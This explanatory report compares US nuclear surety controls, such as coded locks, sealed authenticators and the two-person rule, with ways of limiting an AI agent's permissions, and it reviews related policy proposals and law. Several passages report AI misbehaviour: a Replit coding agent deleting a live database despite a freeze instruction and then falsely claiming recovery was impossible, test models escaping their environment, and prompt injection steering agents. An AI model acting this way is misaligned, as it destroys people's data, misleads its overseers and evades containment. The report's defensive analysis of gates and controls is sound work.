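# Nuclear Surety Controls as a Model for AI Agent Permissions

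## What are nuclear surety controls, and what would they limit in an AI agent?

Nuclear surety is the American term for the policies, procedures and design features that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Two federal departments share responsibility for it. The Department of Energy, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, designs, builds and dismantles the weapons. The Department of Defense, which some newer documents call the Department of War, has custody of them for most of their lives. Only the President may order their use. Coded locks, message checks, paired crews and formal inspections must together make a weapon usable when that order comes and unusable at every other time.

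An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Organizations let agents read records, change settings and run code. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, reports that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. An agent needs enough authority to do its job, but it must not act outside that authority. Nuclear surety has long addressed a similar problem for nuclear weapons.

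### The vocabulary of surety

In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Nuclear Matters Handbook, surety means keeping weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". The department notes that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that binds the armed services, treats a loss of weapon effectiveness as a failure of surety, alongside weapon incidents and unauthorized detonations. The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) defines surety only as safety, security and use control, although it deals elsewhere with sabotage that would stop a weapon from working.

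Safety here means protection against hazards in a weapon's surroundings, such as fire, a crash or lightning. Security is protection against theft, unauthorized access and sabotage. Control means directing nuclear forces so that nobody uses a weapon without authority, and keeping or regaining physical custody of every weapon.

Use control is a narrower idea and the one closest to software permissions. It consists of the measures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use. Delaying a thief until guards recover the weapon is enough. The Department of Energy sets the required delay times in a classified attachment to its order.

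In its strict sense, positive control means that forces act only on an explicit, authenticated order. Official texts also use the term loosely to mean secure custody. The Department of Defense, for example, requires whoever holds a weapon to secure it so that it stays under positive control at all times. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a commentary on rules for testing nuclear weapon systems, uses the term in a third sense, to mean the assurance that weapons can always be used.

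Nuclear surety controls are meant to satisfy what insiders call the always/never rule. A weapon must always work when the President has authorized its use and never work otherwise. In practice, "never" means that before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per credible accident. The Department of Defense likewise defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it will not happen. "Always" refers to reliability, the probability that the weapon performs as its designers intended. The two requirements conflict because every added lock is another part that can jam when a valid order arrives. Designers weigh safety features against performance, so not every American warhead has every available feature.

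The main controls are these:

- Two-person rule: at least two cleared and qualified people are present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to detect and stop a wrong act by the other.
- Permissive action link (PAL): a device in or on a weapon system prevents arming or launch until someone enters the prescribed code.
- Sealed authenticator: a crew checks an order against a code in a sealed container to confirm that the order is genuine.
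- Launch and authorization codes: missile, submarine and bomber crews need a code from outside before they can use their weapons.
- Fail-safe design: components leave the weapon inert when an accident damages it.
- Certification: a military department formally finds, before operations begin, that procedures, people, equipment and software can safely perform their nuclear tasks.

At least one of these controls already has a counterpart of the same name in computing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists a control named dual authorization, "also known as two-person control", under which a privileged command runs only after two authorized people approve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for protecting AI models, applies the control to operations on a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The institute also tells organizations to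 consider the risk of waiting for two approvals when public safety calls for an immediate response, which is an example of the always/never tension.

### How an AI agent acts

A hypothetical agent helps defend a military network using three tools. One reads logs, the records that computers keep of their own activity. Another isolates a single machine from the network, and the third cuts a whole base off from outside networks. The job is plausible, since the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) judged in a July 24 statement that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders".

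The agent works in a loop. An operator sets a goal, such as finding and containing an intruder. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, gives the model that goal and a description of the tools. The model outputs a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and its arguments, such as "isolate, machine 42". This text has no effect until the harness reads it and runs the corresponding code with a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the network accepts as proof of authority. The harness then adds the result, such as a confirmation, an error or log entries, to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model produces its next call from there, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or somebody stops the agent.

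An AI agent is hard to authorize because it chooses its steps after an operator approves its goal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional distributed software, in which programmers fix the sequence of calls in code. An agent composes its sequence while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside data. An operator who approves the goal of containing an intruder has therefore not seen or approved the particular steps the agent will take.

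Zhou and Zhang distinguish several ideas that people often group together as "access." The presence of a tool means that the agent can invoke it, but not that the agent is permitted to. A grant gives the agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Permission at one point does not carry over to the next, so an agent that may read a document is not automatically allowed to send it to anyone.

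An agent's credential matters as much as its model. Many deployments could lend the agent an administrator's login. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) observes that the agent then gets the administrator's access but not the administrator's usual way of using it. A human administrator opens a few logs and thinks twice before disconnecting a base, whereas an agent can read every record the login gives it access to. If an intruder has planted a line in one of those records, it may steer the agent's next call. Every request would still carry a valid credential.

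### Where permission can sit

A limit on the network agent can be built into the model's training, a policy gate, or the target system, which here means the machines and routers.

Developers can train a model to refuse certain acts or to ask first, and operators can add written instructions, but models do not always follow instructions. *ActPlane* (2026), a system for enforcing agent policies inside a computer's operating system, attributes violations to planning errors, side effects of tools and scripts, and prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes hostile text in its data for an instruction. UT Austin's *Authorization you build* teaches the point with a case from July 2025. On the ninth day of a software project on the coding platform Replit, an agent ran a destructive command against the live database despite repeated instructions to freeze all changes. The freeze was only a written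 instruction, and the agent still had a working credential for the database. The command deleted records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, and the agent then falsely reported that recovery was impossible.

A policy gate is software outside the AI model that allows or refuses each action the agent requests, so the model's reasoning cannot override a refusal. *Sapien* (2026), one design for such a gate, connects to a harness at three points. When a request arrives, the gate generates and installs a policy for that task. Before each tool call, it checks whether the policy permits that tool with those arguments. After an allowed call returns, it records the result for use in later decisions. When the gate refuses a call, it returns the argument that failed, the test it failed, and the test's source code. This is sensible for a cooperative agent, which can use these details to correct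 its plan, but no one would design a weapon lock to disclose them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking permissions centrally on every request, because if a system checks them only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" that is still in force.

A gate on tool calls can also miss some actions, because a script that the agent is allowed to run can start other programs that act without making tool calls. *ActPlane* therefore moves enforcement down to the operating system. Permission in the target system goes further, since the router itself rejects a command to disconnect the base unless the request carries a credential that covers exactly that command. These layers can be combined. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, the data owner sets a maximum grant, which a policy for a particular agent can narrow but never widen.

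Nuclear surety has controls at all of these positions. Screening programs test the reliability of the people who handle weapons, which is loosely what training does for a model. Crews act only on a valid order, as a gate would require, and a permissive action link locks the weapon itself. The Department of Energy also ranks safeguards for work on nuclear explosives. Planners should eliminate the hazard if they can, otherwise build in an engineered barrier, preferably a passive one, and use administrative rules where engineering won't work. For the network agent, a written instruction would rank lowest. The top-ranked safeguard would be never issuing a credential for the base-wide cutoff, which fully satisfies the "never" requirement but gives up the "always" requirement.

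### Sorting the three actions

The three tools should have different controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends that operators classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also says that designers and operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. The scale in UT Austin's lecture fits the example well. Observation runs automatically with a limited credential, and a reversible change to something shared requires notice to others. A person must approve the exact effect when it is consequential and external. Irreversible or destructive acts require two people, or an emergency override with stronger logging and a later review.

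| Action | If the agent is wrong | Undoing it | Starting point for permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | The network keeps running, though secrets may enter the model's context | Nothing to repair, but no one can take back a disclosure | Automatic, with a read-only credential |
| Isolate one machine | One user or service loses its connection | Reconnect the machine | Automatic within set limits, with notice to an operator |
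| Cut off the whole base | Every service that relies on outside links stops, possibly during an attack | The links can come back; missed messages and lost hours cannot | Exact approval by one person, probably two |

The cutoff in the last row belongs with the irreversible acts. Switching the links back on is technically easy, but the effects are harder to reverse, and the cutoff may also sever the channel through which a distant commander would order the reconnection. The middle row is less settled, because the one machine might run the base's air traffic control. Isolating a laptop and isolating that machine use the same command with a different argument, so a gate that checks only the name of the tool will miss the difference.

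On a strict reading of the Australian Signals Directorate's advice, the agent should not have the cutoff among its tools, since the guidance limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That is prudent for most organizations. The "always" half of the always/never rule matters more on a military network, because a cutoff that comes an hour late may do little to stop an intruder who is moving from machine to machine.

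Whether a nuclear control transfers to an agent like this one, and in what form, depends partly on what the control assumes about the thing it controls. These assumptions are easy to overlook because nuclear weapons satisfy them so completely. A permissive action link assumes that the weapon will not look for another way to detonate, but models under test at OpenAI in July 2026 found their own way out of the test environment, as the Australian Signals Directorate recounts. The two-person rule assumes that two people will not make the same mistake at the same moment, which may not hold for two copies of the same model. Positive control assumes that there is time to wait for the order.

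## Who proposes nuclear-style controls for AI, and what do the rules now require?

Proposals to apply nuclear-style controls to AI differ mostly in what they would control. One would put a lock on the computing hardware that AI models need. Others would allow only people to carry out certain acts, such as a cyberattack on another country's nuclear command system. Governments have agreed to much less, and most of what they have put in writing concerns the use of nuclear weapons. Almost none of it covers the network agent described above.

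### A lock on computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most literal use of the nuclear precedent. The paper explores ways to govern AI through the specialized chips needed to train it. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, which are physical, countable and made mostly by a handful of companies, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. One option would give regulators, independent auditors or an international body votes and vetoes over very large computing jobs. Modified chips would start a job only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically. The paper cites permissive action links as precedent.

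PALs are a less exact precedent for the proposal by Sastry and colleagues than they seem. The paper describes PALs as systems that require several authorized people to unlock a weapon, but a PAL itself requires only a code. The need for several people comes from the two-person rule and the procedures for releasing the code. The proposal combines these controls by putting a lock in the chip that several parties must agree to open.

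The lock would control whether a job can start, including both training runs and inference jobs, which run a finished model. Once the parties had signed a job that runs the network agent, the chips would process every later tool call without another signature, including the one that cuts off the base. The scheme could stop a developer from training a dangerous model in secret, but it would do little to stop an approved agent from misusing a valid credential.

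The paper calls the idea speculative and suggests that only extreme scenarios might justify it. A shared veto stops one developer from acting alone, but it also lets each veto-holder block useful work. The veto-holders would need to know enough about a job to judge it, and some of those details are commercially sensitive. A related scheme would let a regulator disable chips remotely, but the paper warns that an attacker or a misaligned AI system might use the mechanism against the infrastructure it is supposed to protect.

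### People behind the dangerous acts

Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel who wrote nuclear war plans and served in the Pentagon's command center, is more concerned with controlling actions than chips. In a September 2026 column for Townhall, he asks for a named human to be accountable for each of the most dangerous AI systems, such as models that can design biological threats or run autonomous cyber campaigns. He would also require audit trails, rigorous testing before deployment, a legal power to shut a system down, and "dual control where the harm is irreversible".

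Irreversibility is a practical test because it sorts actions rather than models, as with the network agent's three tools above. Maness does not say who the second controller should be, or whether another AI model could fill the role.

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in September 2026, describes two further proposals, both about attacks by AI agents. They come from participants in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that the US and China should let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes red lines against AI independently deciding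 to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and health care.

Both writers worry that a government could misread an attack by an AI agent. The agent might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under an intruder's control, and the government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the operation.

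Sisson's rule is close to positive control in the strict sense, but it governs only the start of an attack. An agent that a person has properly launched against one network could stray into another, so the rule would also need to limit targets. Jiang's red line would forbid the agent from entering the second network, but the prohibition would not itself stop an agent that is already running.

Jiang also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because each could otherwise use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy. A third suggestion is a military hotline for AI incidents, but there are doubts about the existing hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported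 on them.

### Does the analogy survive copying?

In February 2026 more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the discussion and calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". Governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies lead AI development. Participants doubted that anyone could build an AI equivalent of the nuclear nonproliferation regime in a single step.

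In an essay for the same report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares the technical problems of controlling nuclear weapons and AI. Nonproliferation depends on counting material. By his account, only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a weapon, and inspectors can roughly define in advance how much of each is significant. No one can define an equivalent amount of computing power for a dangerous AI system, because data quality, training methods and model design also matter.

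Sastry and colleagues concede that each year it takes less computing to reach a given level of performance, and that a small specialized model may be dangerous without much computing. Maness, who favors nuclear-style controls, accepts that model weights are easy to copy and concludes that treaties should focus on observable behavior, computing thresholds and prohibited missions.

These objections are strongest against controls that try to keep AI systems scarce, and weaker against controls at the point of action. A router that requires a specific credential before it disconnects a base will block every copy of every model that lacks one. Nuclear weapons are subject to both kinds of control, nonproliferation for the material and use control for the finished weapon. Panda's comparison of computing power with fissile material concerns nonproliferation, so someone can accept it entirely and still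 think coded locks are a good pattern for an agent's permissions.

Copying weakens use control in one respect. Someone who steals a nuclear weapon generally gets its permissive action link too, but copying a model does not copy the policy gate. The armed forces can decide what their own routers accept, but they cannot apply the gate to a stolen copy on someone else's computers.

The difference in ownership also matters because a military network agent may run on the government's machines while a private company trains its model, so neither fully controls the system. The roundtable's participants therefore considered public-private engagement necessary for governing AI.

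Panda does think that one nuclear practice carries over well to AI. Through its Personnel Reliability Program, the United States vets people who work with nuclear weapons. He would want similar vetting for the operators of powerful military AI, partly because of public reports that people's behavior has changed after dealing with AI systems. He acknowledges that the program has had lapses but considers the principle sound.

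The Federation of American Scientists also suggests, as one policy option, that a tool an agency adopts for support work should not move into riskier decisions without a new review, new tests and new authorization. Under this rule, the network agent could not go from reading logs to isolating machines without all three.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Most of the official rules rest on the principle that a person must make or approve the final decision. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls this principle necessary but insufficient. AI can shape the decision before it reaches the person by filtering the information and offering only a few responses. It can also shorten the time for judgment. Leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. All of these cases would count as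 human control under a rule that requires only a human signature.

Kimball gives no measurements of how often people fail in this way, but his remedies are more specific than the principle. He wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and to undergo independent audits. The firebreak is the closest of these to a use-control device because it would work even if the person in the loop made a poor decision.

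Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, view the declarations more favorably. China publicly agreed in 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, which they call a valuable first step, though they add that much work remains. They also report that the Department of Defense currently gives nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. If so, agents are likely to spread first through the parts of the military that the nuclear rules do not cover.

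### The nuclear rules

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is Congress's annual defense policy law. Under *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section mentions the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". These correspond fairly closely to the locks, authenticators and crews of nuclear surety.

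The section is weaker than this list suggests. It is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", and it sets no test, approval procedure or penalty. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while keeping final authorization firmly with humans. The law itself mentions using AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks, which is narrower than letting AI interpret a warning. Its clause on human action covers carrying out the President's decision and does not limit AI's part in the advice the President receives beforehand.

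In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement covers only nuclear use. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by The Straits Times, considers it an important point of agreement but also sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, which deals with AI in nuclear command, control and communications, does not bind member states.

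### Conventional weapons and networks

The main American rule for conventional weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires a review process. The Arms Control Association notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the phrase has never been clearly defined. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover an agent whose only tools act on a network.

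In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more specific in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a means to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting. The testing requirement may be hard to meet, because the Pentagon office that would check whether systems work against adaptive adversaries faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

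None of this is law. The House passed its version of the NDAA in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill that month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, as The Legal 500 reported in *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

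Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on June 2, comes closer to covering agents on networks. It would create a category of high-consequence applications that includes AI for nuclear targeting or launch, support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, and cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Defense Department's own systems. Before the department could deploy such an application, an official ranked at or above an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that it met the bill's requirements. These include realistic testing, a record of known failure modes, logging, fallback procedures, and clear operator instructions for overriding or terminating the system. Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice, but in extraordinary circumstances the department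 could deploy first and notify Congress within 48 hours.

| Text | Status | What it covers | The network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Enacted statement of policy | Nuclear safeguards | Outside, unless it touches nuclear systems |
| Biden–Xi statement | Political commitment | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Outside |
| Resolution 80/23 | Non-binding | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Outside, unless it touches nuclear systems |
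| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the department | Autonomy in weapon systems | Outside |
| Senate committee's draft NDAA | Not law | Autonomous weapons and military AI, with a ban on AI nuclear launch decisions | Doubtful, since the requirements center on the use of force |
| Gillibrand's bill | Not law | Nuclear use, lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, some cyber operations | Possibly, depending on its effects |

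Even Gillibrand's bill might not cover the network agent, because the agent defends the department's own systems and is not supposed to affect anyone else's. The Secretary of Defense could still add it to the category under a clause on applications whose malfunction might cause deaths or a major mission failure. Cutting off a whole base at the wrong time could cause either. The senior official would then approve the agent once, before deployment. The bill's requirements for that approval do not include having a person authorize each cutoff, so the procedure is more like certifying a nuclear weapon system than entering the code that unlocks a weapon.

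## How do codes and sealed authenticators prevent unauthorized nuclear use?

The United States developed coded locks for nuclear weapons because of a custody problem in Europe. By the early 1960s it had placed nuclear bombs, missiles and artillery shells in NATO countries, and allied crews were to deliver some of them in a war. American custodial officers kept formal control, but the weapons were kept among allied troops. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, officials in Washington feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged individual might try to fire one. President John F. Kennedy also wondered whether the arrangement was legal under American law. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons until plans for a lock were under way.

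### The lock Kennedy ordered

Sandia, a federal weapons laboratory, already had a switch that could prevent unauthorized use, although its engineers had invented it for safety. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts the history from documents and conversations with those involved. A missile warhead can carry a sensor that keeps it inert until the sensor detects the forces of flight, but a demolition charge that soldiers carry into place is not subjected to any forces so distinctive. The switch that Donald Wilkes invented at Sandia closed only when it received a set series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, and those pulses could serve the same purpose as the forces of flight.

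The physicist Harold Agnew saw that the switch could also help prevent unauthorized use, because a weapon that needed coded pulses would be of little use to anyone without the code. In December 1960 he had traveled as scientific adviser with Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members were worried about custody of nuclear weapons.

Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that military officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. Bellovin is a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance and works from public records. Stevens adds that the services insisted on changing the name from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link". According to Bellovin, the generals accepted the locks because they could place locked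 weapons near the front line with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

On June 6, 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in the NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. He did so in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), usually cited as National Security Action Memorandum 160. He chose the widest of five options, which included weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost an estimated $23.4 million and take until August 1964. The narrowest option covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program top priority the following March.

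Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had described several possible purposes for such a lock. It could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political demand for American control, or prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle. The hardest purpose was to keep a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. He did not think it could fully deal with seizure until engineers had developed weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tampered with the lock.

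There is some disagreement about whom the locks were for. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, a mailing-list post named after a disputed claim about Minuteman missiles, argues that PALs addressed the capture of weapons and had nothing to do with American launch officers. His argument fits the missile crews in the United States, whom Kennedy's order did not cover. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on PALs for those missiles until a feasibility report was ready. But his argument is too narrow for Europe, where Kennedy's order did cover American forces and Wiesner counted "our own" forces among those who might act without authority.

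### From combination locks to coded switches

The crash program used whichever control would fit each type of weapon. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles were to have an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take one, technicians would put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. For artillery shells and short-range missiles, custodians would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, which posed a separate problem because it was so small and so likely to be sent to the front.

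These stopgap mechanical combination locks still made up half of all PALs in 1981, according to Bellovin. Most modern American systems include what the Department of Defense calls a multiple-code coded switch. Bellovin lists separate arming codes for different groups of weapons, as well as codes for disarming, testing and changing the code itself. A headquarters can therefore release one group of weapons without the rest, and a technician can test a lock without learning the arming code.

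Newer locks also limit guessing. Bellovin gives code lengths of six or twelve digits and reports that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. If a code has *d* random digits and the lock allows *n* different guesses, the chance of guessing it is *n*/10^*d*. The true limits are not public, but with ten guesses an intruder would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a four-digit code, 1 in 100,000 for six digits, and 1 in 100 billion for twelve. Without a limit, a longer code would only make the search take longer.

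A limit on wrong code entries also has a drawback, because a weapon that disables itself to stop a thief becomes unusable to its owner too. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) calls the wider danger "denial of authorized use". The term covers any unauthorized act that would prevent a weapon from working when the President wants it, including creating the impression that a critical component has failed. A designer must therefore set the limit high enough to allow for mistakes by a tired crew with the right code, but low enough to stop a thief who keeps guessing.

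Someone must decide who holds the code to an electronic lock. In a memorandum on the early program, General Maxwell Taylor wrote that people working on the devices needed to know, among other things, which level of the chain of command would hold it. Wiesner answered that any level could. Keeping the code at a high headquarters gives the tightest control but depends on a working communications link to the weapon. In an emergency, the headquarters could give the code to the American custodian in the field, which would restore both the readiness and the risk that existed before the locks. Two Sandia engineers, Don Cotter and Leon Smith, later helped officers in Europe design a system for managing the codes and releasing them on the President's authority.

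### Three codes with different jobs

"The nuclear codes" are three kinds of secret, though people often speak of them as one. A PAL code unlocks a weapon. A launch or authorization code allows a crew to use the missile, submarine or aircraft that delivers the weapon, an arrangement that the Department of Defense calls system coded control. A sealed authenticator helps a crew decide whether an order is genuine, but doesn't unlock anything.

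| Code | What checks it | What a match establishes | Who lacks it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL code | A device in or on the weapon | Someone has entered the code that releases this weapon | Those who guard, move or carry the weapon |
| Launch or authorization code | Equipment in the missile system, submarine or bomber | The crew has received a code from outside | The crew |
| Sealed authenticator | The crew, by comparing it with the order | The order came from someone with the matching code | Anyone who has not opened the container |

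A PAL differs from system coded control mainly in location. Bellovin explains that a PAL is part of the weapon, while a separate system controls the launch vehicle. A PAL therefore suits weapons that an enemy might capture, while a launch code suits a missile in a silo, where the main concern is that the crew might fire it without an order.

System coded control works differently in each part of the force. In a bomber, a circuit in the aircraft prevents the crew from using its bombs or cruise missiles until the code is entered. According to public accounts, a submarine carries a key needed for launch in a safe, and nobody on board knows the combination until it arrives with the order. Bellovin dates the completion of the submarine system to 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's decision on the weapons in Europe.

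The President also carries a small card with a code that identifies him to the officers who take his order. A military aide follows him with a briefcase, the "football", which contains attack options and the means to communicate. Neither the card nor the briefcase can arm a warhead. According to Bellovin, the codes in the briefcase are for authorization and are not PAL codes.

### One order, from the President to a missile crew

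An order to launch a Minuteman III, the American missile kept ready in underground silos, passes through a series of checks. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the steps in Washington. If satellites detect missiles heading for the United States, officers and advisers confer by secure line and bring in the President. As soon as the President wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference, which a senior officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon sets up and manages. The President can pick an option from the "black book" in the briefcase, ask planners to draft a new one, or wait.

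After the President gives an order and the officers confirm his identity, the command center turns the decision into an emergency action message, a coded military order sent to missile launch centers, submarines and other commands. Backup staff and equipment are in the air or ready to fly within minutes, in case an attack destroys the command center. One type of aircraft can relay the order to the crews, or launch Minuteman missiles if the underground launch centers are out of action.

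In public descriptions of the procedure, two officers in a launch control center receive a message ordering a launch and take a sealed authenticator from a safe with two locks that neither can open alone. They unseal the authenticator and compare its code with the one in the message, and both must agree that the order is valid. If the codes differ, the order is invalid, however urgent the message sounds.

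The sender and the crew hold matching codes made in advance. The crew's copy is sealed, and an unbroken seal is evidence that no one has read it since. A few characters are then enough to show where a message came from, which matters when communications are slow. The radio link to submerged submarines that Bellovin described in 2004 carried one bit per minute, so a 60-bit code would have taken an hour.

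After the crew matches the authenticator, they still need the launch code, which the message must also supply and a machine checks. The sealed authenticator guards against an impostor, who would not have the code that matches the one in the crew's safe. Two officers who decided to fire without an order would have no launch code to enter.

Once the order is authenticated and the launch code is entered, the two officers turn their launch keys at the same time. The crew of another launch control center must do the same before the missiles will launch, so at least four people in two places must act on the order. The two-person rule governs how closely the two officers must watch each other.

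US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear strike, also measures the "always" side of the always/never rule. The Nautilus Institute quotes the command's definition of command and control reliability, which is the probability that crews receive a valid emergency action message and take every action needed to commit a weapon. The command has reason to measure this because small chances of failure add up over several steps. If an order must pass six steps and each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six will work about 94% of the time (0.99^6 ≈ 0.94). Backup aircraft and duplicate radio links recover some of the reliability lost to the checks.

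### What the codes rely on

This protection depends on keeping the weapon and the code apart. The people closest to a weapon have the training and equipment to use it but not the code, which is held by people elsewhere. Bellovin infers from published work on weapon safety that the lock does not contain the vital secret either, so studying the device would not reveal it. He reports that any PAL codes kept at air bases are encrypted. He admits that he has no definite knowledge of how PALs work inside, but the broad arrangement agrees with the official descriptions.

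When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had physical control of many nuclear weapons on its territory but could not readily use them, because they depended on electronic locks and a command system that Russia controlled. The Soviet Union had earlier trusted supervision more. Bellovin recounts that it declined an American offer of PAL technology in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". The army, the KGB and a political officer each had a part in control.

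Stevens explains the timing of use control by comparing it with safety. Both rely on switches that are normally open and must close before a weapon can arm. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, whereas a use-control switch should close as soon as possible after a proper order, so that the forces are ready to act. Sandia has kept the two functions in separate hardware and separate departments because a shared part would have to meet both demands. Unlike a use-control code, the signal that operates a safety switch only has to be one that no accident would produce, and Bellovin notes that it is not secret.

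Once the crew has the code, the lock can no longer distinguish between the use the President ordered and any other use of that weapon. An article on limited nuclear war in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about the whole command system, which concentrates on preventing unauthorized use before the President has authorized any. The article argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that tight control does not allow. Separate codes for separate groups of weapons reduce the problem but do not remove it.

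Authentication establishes who gave an order, not whether the order is lawful, sensible or based on true information. Knight-Boyle stresses that the President need not consult anyone and can order a strike even if every adviser objects. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the launch system is "not designed to debate the decision". Most of the scrutiny comes before the order. Lawyers review the prepared options while planners are drafting them, and the warning system compares data from satellites and ground radars, which work on different physical principles, so that one faulty sensor is less likely to cause a false alarm. But radar might not detect a missile until about ten minutes after launch, and the President could decide before then. An order based on a false alarm would pass every check described here. Likewise, the network agent could hold a valid credential and still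 act on false information.

A lock also works only if its designers know what to block. Drawing on his study of PALs, Bellovin advises computer security specialists to find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it. Weapon designers can do this because they know exactly what has to happen inside a weapon before it can detonate, and they build the weapon so that this cannot happen without the code. The Department of Energy also requires use-control features to be working at the earliest possible point in assembly and to stay in place until the latest possible point in dismantlement. Someone who wanted the same assurance about disconnecting a base would have to know every command, script and account that could disconnect it.

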